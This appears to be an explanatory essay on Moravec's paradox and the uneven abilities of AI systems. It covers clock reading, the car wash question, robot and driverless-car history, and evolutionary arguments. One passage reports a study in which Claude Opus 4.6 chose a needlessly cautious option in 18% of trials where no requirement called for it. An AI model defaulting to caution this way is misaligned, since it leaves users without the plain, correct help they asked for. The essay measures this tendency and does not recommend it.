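# Moravec's paradox and jagged intelligence: why AI systems that solve hard problems fail easy ones

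## Why is it surprising when AI fails an easy task?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as formal reasoning, are often easier for machines than tasks people find easy, such as perception and movement. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation in 1988 about the robots and computer programs of his day. The AI systems behind chatbots now present a related puzzle, known as "jagged intelligence". They solve problems that almost no one can, then make mistakes that few people would make. Some researchers regard these mistakes as gaps in training that further training will fill, while others see them as signs that the systems lack some general ability.

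### An olympiad medal and a clock face

The usual illustration pairs mathematics with clocks, and both halves of it appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.6% of the time in March 2026, and people were right 90.1% of the time. (The highlights at the front of the chapter give 50.1% for the model.)

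These results come from two different models. The clock score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, though The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) attributes both results to a single model. The contrast still holds, since Google's own Gemini 3 Pro scores only 28.9% on the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

Reading a clock takes a few small steps: finding the hands, telling the hour hand from the minute hand, judging where each one points, and converting the two positions into a time. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. Stanford HAI puts the models' median error, when they are wrong, at between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Models may be off by this much because they confuse the two hands, whereas people misjudge the minute hand only slightly.

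Scores have still risen fast. When Alek Safar first ran ClockBench in 2025, the best of 11 models scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. For models newer than GPT-5.4, the evidence is indirect. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* describes a 2026 experiment with an image generator that draws clocks showing a requested time. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small program built only for reading clocks checked the drawings. For quarter-hour times, they found the requested time in 71.8%, 63.1% and 77.7% of the images, respectively. For times whose minutes were not multiples of five, GPT-5.6 fell to 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 to 46.7%, while the specialised program stayed at 77.6%. The generator seems to have drawn both sets about equally well, so the two models' lower results are probably mostly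 due to misreading.

The 50.6% describes the models of March 2026 and may well understate how accurately those of December read clocks. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.5 models report the positions of the hands on several thousand generated dials. After Cazzaniga sorted the readings into classes such as "correct" and "ten past ten", the two readers agreed on 96% to 97% of dials. Agreement is weaker evidence than measured accuracy, because two readers can make the same error, and many of the dials showed the same ten-past-ten pose.

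### The car wash question

The other well-known example doesn't involve vision. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to the car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The advice is useless because the car has to be at the car wash.

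Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper. On a single try, 42 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. The wrong answers gave similar reasons, such as that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, which would be sensible advice for a trip to a café. Some right answers were also badly reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run because, it argued, walking burns calories, which take energy to produce as food. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose walking.

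Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer, and only 71.5% chose driving. So "easy" cannot mean that nobody gets it wrong. Respondents chose between two buttons and had little reason to think, which may explain some of the wrong answers, but the result is still a reason not to compare models with a person who never makes mistakes.

Newer models do better on the original question, but the improvement is hard to interpret. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Marina Danilevsky says the puzzle no longer works because models have since learned it from the web. Yet in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose walking and 12 driving. The answer also depends heavily on the surrounding instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials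 when a short reasoning template accompanied the question. When the same template was placed inside two versions of a longer commercial prompt, the model chose driving in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with the other.

A model may also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at every distance, so a model that understood that the car was needed would prefer driving equally at all of them. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking fell with distance, along nearly the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount, which in six models was too little to change the answer at short distances. The seventh answered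 "drive" because its preference for walking started low, even for the coffee shop trip.

To separate understanding from a general leaning towards the cautious option, Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions. In each pair a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice, as when a couch becomes a lamp, which one can carry. Their measure, selectivity, is

S = p(cautious option when the requirement applies) − p(cautious option when it does not).

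A model that always responds to the requirement scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where it wasn't needed, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their ratings also decided which questions went into the test. One of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher than the human raters, at 0.88.

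Models from mid-2026 still often failed new questions of a similar kind. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and padded them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%.

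In the same year, AI systems did well at hard mathematics. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This statement about the limits of efficient algebraic computation had been open since the late 1970s.

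### What a language model is, and how it learns

Most of the systems in these examples are language models, programs that take a stretch of text and compute the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has an answer. Models that accept pictures first turn them into similar tokens. Many recent models also write out their working at length before they answer, which vendors call "thinking". Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that failed the car wash question were typically small or had this working switched off.

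Developers build such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token. This gives the model its breadth, but also makes it depend on what people have written down. As Metz (2026) points out in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, the internet holds comparatively little about the physical world. People rarely have reason to write, for example, that washing a car requires the car to be there.

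Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining rewards resemblance to existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards results, even when the model reaches them by methods that no existing text contains. It suits mathematics and programming best, where answers can be checked and code can be tested. Good scores are harder to define in creative writing or philosophy, and Metz reports that the method works less well there. Correcting a chatbot in conversation can influence the rest of that exchange, but the model doesn't change until its developer trains it again.

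Nearly every figure above comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A model may have seen the questions during training, which inflates its score, and some questions are faulty. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. Results also depend on how researchers choose the questions. Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote theirs using a strong model's failures, so their results show that a weakness exists but not how often it would affect an ordinary user.

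### Why success at hard tasks misleads

People assume that someone who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, so nobody asks an olympiad medallist to read a clock. The assumption is sound for people because their abilities go together. The medallist learned to tell the time years before learning to write proofs, and whatever helps a person with one kind of problem tends to help with others. In 2024 remarks quoted by Metz, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, said that human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, while a language model can be excellent at one task and fail badly at a closely related one.

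Exam results show that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranks eighteen exams by the average mark of the human candidates and again by the marks of several models. If people and models found the same exams hard, the rank correlation would be close to 1. It was 0.04 and 0.02 for two of the open models, and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five commercial ones. Eighteen exams are too few to rule out a weak correlation, but a strong one should have been visible. People found Mathematics 2025 the hardest, with an average of 4.78 out of 10, while the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 10 on it.

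Failure on an easy task is surprising because people who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones, and we expect the same of AI. It also causes practical trouble, because a user who has watched a model solve a difficult problem has learned less than they might think about how it will handle a simple one.

### Two explanations

One explanation, the uneven-profile view, is that the system is broadly capable but has a local gap in its capability profile, which is its set of scores across many kinds of task. On this view, the gap comes from how developers trained the system. Supporters can point to the rise in clock scores and to a follow-up by Wu and colleagues. They took requests that a model had recognised as flawed but gone along with anyway, removed the misleading framing and asked again. The models could often supply the relevant common sense, which suggests that they had the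 knowledge but did not apply it. Supporters of this view expect gaps to shrink as developers find them and train against them. "The valleys in the technology are closing," the economist Alex Imas told Metz. The profile may never match a human's, but the system could still be highly capable.

According to the missing-ability view, the failures occur because current systems lack one general ability. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of adaptation to new problems, told Metz that AI has many skills but no general intelligence. In March 2026 he released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Untrained people can solve all of them, but the leading systems had mastered none when the set was released. If Chollet is right, training a model on clocks teaches it to read clocks but doesn't give it the general ability. People who hold this view expect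 repaired failures to return in new forms wherever a task differs enough from the training material, until someone finds a way to build that ability.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim of this type. Its tasks require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to follow one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. More reasoning barely helped the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack a distinct capability, active observation. That would explain trouble with ropes and perhaps clocks, but not with the car wash problem, which involves no picture.

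Much of the evidence fits either account. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. On the missing-ability view, the models learned some pictures without learning to read clocks. On the uneven-profile view, the 5,000 images were too few and too alike. The two views differ more clearly in what they predict for easy tasks that no developer has yet trained for. If the uneven-profile view is right, each new generation of models should get more of these tasks right without special preparation, whereas if the missing-ability view is right, models should keep failing them at a high rate even as their scores on known tests approach 100%.

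## What did Moravec claim about robots, and has it held up?

The puzzle of why AI fails at easy tasks began with machines that could plan far better than they could see or move. Moravec built such machines, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought they struggled because computers were about a million times too slow for perception and movement, and he expected computers to catch up within decades. Enough time has passed to check much of this.

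### Good planners, poor eyes

Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Researchers at MIT and Stanford then connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that such programs could work with real objects. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Moravec judged that they did much worse than a six-month-old baby.

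Much of the difficulty was in interpreting camera images. To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers, each recording the shade or colour of one point, and a good picture needs about a million of them. According to Moravec's *Mobile Robots* (1984), researchers gave the first programs bright cubes on a dark tabletop, a setting known as the blocks world, rather than scenes with people, trees or teacups. Even there, the robots needed some luck to locate and grab a block.

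Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, had the same lopsided abilities. Its planning program, STRIPS, used a set of basic actions, each defined by the conditions it required and the changes it would make. To get a block off a platform, STRIPS planned for Shakey to find a wedge, push it against the platform, drive up it and push the block off. In 1984, Moravec still considered STRIPS unmatched. But Shakey's vision program needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, and the robot only ever carried out the plan in pieces.

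The Stanford Cart, which Moravec worked on, navigated real, cluttered spaces. It took pictures, located a few dozen corners of objects in three dimensions, planned a path around them, moved one metre and repeated the process. Each step took 10 to 15 minutes, so crossing a large room took about five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. According to *Stanford Cart in 1979*, a page on Carnegie Mellon's robotics site, the Cart was state of the art but blundered every few tens of metres.

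In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. "Impossible" must refer to the computers of the time, because the same book predicted humanlike performance from $10,000 personal computers within forty years.

In 1991 Moravec estimated that the average computer was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His observation included common sense early on, so the car wash question is closer to it than it might seem. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

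### Skills that people don't notice

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered an explanation for the researchers' surprise: "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work perfectly. Chess players can explain some of the reasons for a move, which gives a programmer somewhere to start, but hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face.

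In replies to critics published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec argued that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, three leaders of early AI, had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most intuitive ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

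Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to the problems AI researchers chose. He later wrote that early researchers had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had not counted telling a cup from a chair or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. From the mid-1980s he built robots with no central planner and no detailed map. Their control programs had layers, each linking sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places it could see in the distance. A higher layer could override a lower one, but if the higher layer failed, the robot still avoided obstacles. Brooks hoped to reach more intelligent behaviour by adding layers to a machine that already worked in the real world.

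Moravec also wanted to start from perception and movement. Unlike Brooks, he thought a useful robot needed a good map of its surroundings, and making one takes a lot of computing.

The best-known short version of the paradox comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *The Language Instinct* (1994) he wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems were things a four-year-old can do, such as recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He therefore predicted that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

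Machines have since progressed unevenly on Pinker's four examples. Phones recognise faces, and chatbots answer questions that no four-year-old could, but handling ordinary objects in an unfamiliar room is still a research problem. The job forecast has held up best for physical work. Gardeners and cooks have little to fear from today's robots, but much of a receptionist's work is conversation, which machines became good at before manual work.

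### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec's argument that slow hardware was the problem rests largely on one calculation, which he set out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He looked for a part of the nervous system that did something engineers already knew how to program, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina senses light and also detects edges and movement. It sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, one for each small patch of the image, and processes about ten such images a second.

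Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one comparable detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second.

Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so this is 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

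1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that efficiency and one-thirtieth is just the value needed to make the figures match.

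The scaling step is also shaky. Moravec's own figures put the retina at about 100 million neurons and the brain at about 100 billion, so scaling by neurons rather than by size gives a factor of only 1,000 and an answer a hundred times smaller. His estimate in *Mind Children* used a factor between the two, 10,000, and came to 10 trillion operations a second. All these estimates assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation with its tissue as the retina does, and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently, although nobody knows how most of it works. Moravec himself, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), called the extrapolation risky and offered it only until something better emerged.

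Even as a rough guide, the calculation explains how a slow computer could look clever. Electronic circuits do arithmetic efficiently, while a person doing a long calculation on paper uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Moravec calculated that a brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform the early computers a millionfold. On this account, machines caught up with people first at arithmetic and then at chess because people use their brains so inefficiently for both. People use their brains far more efficiently to see and move, which Moravec attributed to those abilities having had much longer to evolve.

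Moravec also used the calculation to explain AI's slow progress. General computer power grew by a factor of 100,000 between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories short of money moved to smaller, cheaper machines. After 1990 that power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across whole countries. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the field should therefore give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec's history of chess offers a partial answer. Computer companies kept lending chess teams their fastest machines, and chess programs kept improving during the decades when most of AI was stuck.

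Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape being flooded by rising water, which represents computer performance. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. In 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he thought that at that rate it would cover the peaks within another half-century. He saw the paradox as a temporary stage in the development of machines. This puts him closer to the previous section's uneven-profile view, although he blamed slow computers and its present supporters blame training.

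### The timetable

Moravec gave dates for his predictions and later assessed them himself. In the *Preface* (1998) to a later book, he found that the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up well, with "one big exception", which was that there were still no mobile robots to help around the house. He had hoped that the simple security and cleaning robots of the 1980s would develop into machines that could perceive their surroundings and roam freely, but customers hadn't bought them and the companies had failed. He then wrote "this time for sure!" and set new dates.

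| Forecast | Made in | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Universal" robots that climb stairs and handle most objects | 1991 | 2000–2010 | No robot on sale does this reliably |
| Robots that adjust their behaviour through reward and punishment | 1991 | 2010–2020 | Robots do learn, but often by copying human demonstrations |
| Small vacuum-cleaning robots for the home | 1998 | 2005 | On sale from 2002 |
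| Home computers that run 100 trillion instructions a second | 1998 | Before 2030 | Graphics cards reach a comparable speed |
| Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer | 1988 | 2028 | Not yet |
| Machines match people at movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction | 1998 | About 2048 | Not yet, though conversation came early |

Of these forecasts, the one about vacuum cleaners was the most accurate. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba in 2002. Early models bounced around a room without mapping it, which was closer to Brooks's approach than to Moravec's. Later models did much of what Moravec had described in 2000, including learning the layout of a home and driving back to a dock to empty their dust.

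The forecast about computing speed also came true. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a $1,999 graphics card released in January 2025, performs about 105 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. Most AI programs need these operations, though they aren't quite the same as the general-purpose instructions Moravec counted. He also expected computer memory to keep growing in step with speed, but it hasn't. He estimated that a brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, about three thousand times the card's 32,000.

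Faster computers may have been necessary for the universal robots Moravec forecast, but they were not enough. In 1991 he wrote that the first of these robots would need a billion operations a second. High-end personal computers reached that speed around 2000, but by then he had raised the requirement to 5 billion instructions a second (5,000 MIPS). A single graphics card now performs 100,000 times as many operations a second as his original figure, but nobody sells a robot that can be set to almost any simple chore.

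Moravec partly foresaw how AI models would be built. In 1998 he observed that the best programs for a computer running 1 million instructions per second were hand-crafted, but that at 100 million there were so many settings to adjust that learning programs adjusted them better than people. He also expected manufacturers to train robots on large computers and then copy the results into many smaller ones, which is roughly how developers now build and distribute AI models. He was less perceptive about neural networks, the method behind these models, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. In 1991 he listed them among the well-publicised fads that produced showcase demonstrations and then bogged down on real problems.

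### Vision after 2012

At the start of 2012, people could still prove to a website that they weren't machines by reading distorted letters. Pinker used this example in *Why Robot Maids Won’t Do the Dishes* (2012) to show that computers were much worse than people at recognising shapes. He wrote that no algorithm could read the letters, "at least for the time being".

This changed within two years. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). An answer counted as wrong only if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. The network's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. It learned what objects look like from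 1.2 million labelled photographs, without hand-written descriptions, by adjusting some 60 million internal numbers over about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues reported in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery* (2013) that a network of this kind could read the hardest category of one widely used distorted-text test with 99.8% accuracy.

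The basic method was decades old. Much of what was new was the amount of computing power and the number of labelled photographs, so Moravec was partly right about hardware. But the fast graphics cards would have been little use without the photographs, which other researchers had collected from the web and paid people to label.

In 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94%, slightly below the 5.1% of a practised human labeller. Reports that computers could see better than people were exaggerated, partly because the ImageNet categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart. A program that had memorised the breeds gained an advantage that had little to do with seeing well. Naming the main object in a photograph is also only a small part of vision, and models were still misreading clock faces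 more than ten years after the contest.

### Driverless cars

If Moravec was right, driving should be hard for machines, because it combines perception with movement, at speed and among unpredictable people. It was hard, but machines can now largely do it. Waymo, Google's sister company, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but it covers many miles and the difference is large.

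The remaining failures involve situations that people handle easily. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Most human drivers understand at once what a row of police cars across the road means, so a system can have far fewer injury crashes than people do and still mishandle a situation that hardly any of them would. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

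Driverless cars also took much longer to become a product than Moravec's experience suggested. In 2000 he estimated that techniques reached commercial mobile robots about a decade after they first worked in experiments. Experimental vehicles drove across entire countries in the 1990s, mostly without help. Waymo's cars were on public roads by 2009, but the roboticist Benjie Holson says he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

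Moravec's account of industrial robots may explain why the last stage is slow. The robots sold in the 1980s and 1990s often ran for a month without a fault, then got stuck in a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs, and customers sent them back. Buyers would tolerate a mistake only about once every six months. Engineers could meet that standard by fixing failures in order of frequency, but only on routes laid out in advance. Robots on an open road or in someone's kitchen keep running into problems that no one has seen before.

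### Backflips and peanut butter

Robots can now do things that would have astonished Moravec's contemporaries, but these are often not the most useful things. Fortune reported from a conference in December 2025 that humanoid robots could run, dance, kickbox and do backflips, but many still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Part of the reason may be that a backflip involves little more than the robot's own body and a flat floor, which engineers can describe precisely and simulate many times, while a glass can be anywhere on the table, full or empty, wet or dry. In *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025), a research summary from the University of Pennsylvania, Michael Posa judged that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity.

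In September 2025, Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games" to draw attention to the useful skills. The test has 15 household tasks in five categories, with one task at bronze, silver and gold level in each. He demonstrated the tasks himself, and expected it to take a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest ones.

Most of these tasks took about three months to achieve. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published that December by a San Francisco robotics company, describes robots that reached gold in three categories by going through a self-closing door while holding it open, picking up a key and using it in a lock, and washing a greasy pan with a sponge. They reached silver in the other two categories by turning a sock inside out and picking up mock dog waste with a plastic bag. They also made a peanut butter sandwich, a silver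 task that the company thought was harder than using the key because spreading peanut butter with a knife takes a delicate touch.

The system behind this is a vision-language-action model called π0.6. It works much like the language models described earlier, except that it takes in camera images along with words and produces movements of the robot's arms. The developers train it in three stages. They start with a model already trained on text and pictures, which gives it some information about what a sponge is and what people do with one. Next, they train it on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Finally, they fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on recordings of the particular task they want. To make the fine-tuning recordings, a person operates the robot by remote control and repeats the task hundreds of times, by Holson's account. Most of the Olympic tasks needed less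 than nine hours of these recordings.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence says that it did not try for the highest possible success rate, and that reinforcement learning could raise it. Even so, a household product would have to be far more reliable. If a robot did ten chores a day and its owner would tolerate only one failure in six months, as Moravec's industrial customers did, it would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

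For comparison, Physical Intelligence took a standard model trained on text and pictures and fine-tuned it for the same tasks, skipping the middle stage of general robot training. This model completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through on average. So knowing about sponges from text and pictures is nearly useless for washing a pan unless the model has also learned from robots in motion. An outsider chose the tasks, which also counts in the system's favour, since companies usually pick demonstrations that suit their machines.

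Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026) credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total seems to include peeling an orange, which the company doesn't count because its robot needed a metal tool that the rules did not allow. In an interview for the article, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says they are at least six.

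Holson has since published a harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, taking out the rubbish, and getting into a car and buckling the seat belt. For the rubbish task, the robot has to pull the bag from the bin, carry it through a door, down two or three steps and through a gate, put it in the large bin outside and haul that bin to the kerb. Small chances of failure add up over a task this long. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish the job only about 60% of the time.

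### Data, hardware or learning?

Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox is really about a shortage of data, and that it should fade as robots supply more. People leave the obvious out of what they write, as with the car wash, and they can't describe how they move an arm while scrubbing a pan. That inability, which Minsky also noted, once stopped programmers from writing rules for such skills, and it now keeps the skills out of the text that models learn from.

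Some of the failures do come from the robot's body. Physical Intelligence skipped the gold task in laundry, hanging up a dress shirt that starts inside out, because its gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. The same gripper cannot peel an orange without a tool. Holson had expected robots to need a sense of touch to insert a key or spread peanut butter, and touch sensors are still fragile, expensive and far behind cameras. But Physical Intelligence's robots did both tasks without force sensors. A camera on the wrist films the rubber fingertips and the object as they bend, and the model learns to judge the force from the images. For these two tasks, at least, more demonstrations made up for the lack of touch.

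Two-legged robots are also a safety risk. Staying upright takes sudden, powerful movements that can hurt someone nearby, and a humanoid that loses power falls over. Holson would rather put arms and a head on a wheeled base, which avoids most of these risks but handles stairs poorly.

He worries most about reliability when conditions change. A robot that can turn a sock inside out in the laboratory may fail with a different sock, on another table or under different lighting. Each step towards handling this variety seems to take about ten times as much data, so days of recording become weeks or months. Posa notes that the industry has invested heavily in the idea that large-scale data will do for robots what it did for language, but that robotics still lags far behind. Physical Intelligence hopes to avoid the tenfold increases through broader general training, so that each new task needs fewer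 recordings, and by learning from people's movements and the robots' own practice. If that works, data was the main obstacle, but if the amount of data needed keeps multiplying, the way the models learn is also a problem. A person who can turn one sock inside out does not need weeks of practice to manage another.

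## Does evolution explain which tasks machines find hard?

Moravec thought people see and move so much better than robots because their ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years. This is still the usual explanation of the paradox. Ege Erdil revised it in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), written for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and used it to forecast which kinds of work AI would take over first. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the evolutionary explanation is dubious and that nobody had ever checked whether the paradox is true.

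### A billion years of practice

Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that evolution has had far longer to improve the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving than to improve abstract thought. Animals have sensed and moved for something like a billion years, and in every generation those that did it better tended to leave more offspring. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so it has gone through few improvements. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

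If Moravec was right, human vision is harder for engineers to match than human logic because vision has improved over a billion years of evolution, while logic is recent and people are not very good at it. The same history would explain why people misjudge which is harder. Reasoning feels hard because they are bad at it, and seeing and walking feel easy because nearly everyone inherits excellent vision and balance, which work without conscious effort.

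Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared human calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. The ripples can form only when the water is calm, and people can calm it only imperfectly, by concentrating hard. That is why moving beads on an abacus is easier than holding numbers in the head. A computer is more like a shallow pan, which has no turbulence.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring how hard a skill is for machines from how long ago it evolved. As Erdil points out, animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Something besides age must make a skill hard to copy.

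### What the genome leaves to learning

Erdil starts with how much information evolution could have passed on through the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Describing them all at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has 3 billion letters, which he puts at 400 megabytes, though at two bits a letter it comes to 750 megabytes. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the connections.

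He concludes that evolution shaped the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that each brain has to learn the rest during its lifetime. That makes evolution more like engineers designing a model and deciding how it will learn than like training the model, which is the usual comparison.

The genome is too small to list every connection in a brain, but a short set of instructions can still build a complex structure. A foal walks within hours of birth, with almost no practice, so its genes must supply much of the skill itself, not just a way to learn it. Human babies are born with far less skill, which makes Erdil's conclusion more plausible for people than for horses.

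He then estimates how much computing a lifetime of learning takes. Each connection fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. This gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole brain. The lower figure is the same as Moravec's estimate from the retina. Thirty years contain about a billion seconds, so

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

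On this estimate, one Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI in 2024, has about as much processing power as a brain. Thirty years of human learning would therefore take about as much computing as one H100 does in thirty years.

Developers already use more computing power than this to train their leading models, and far more data than a person ever takes in. Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. If models have more computing power and data but people still do better at some task, the brain must have a better algorithm for it. The brain's algorithm needn't be better for every task. Even medium-sized language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them, which no human can do.

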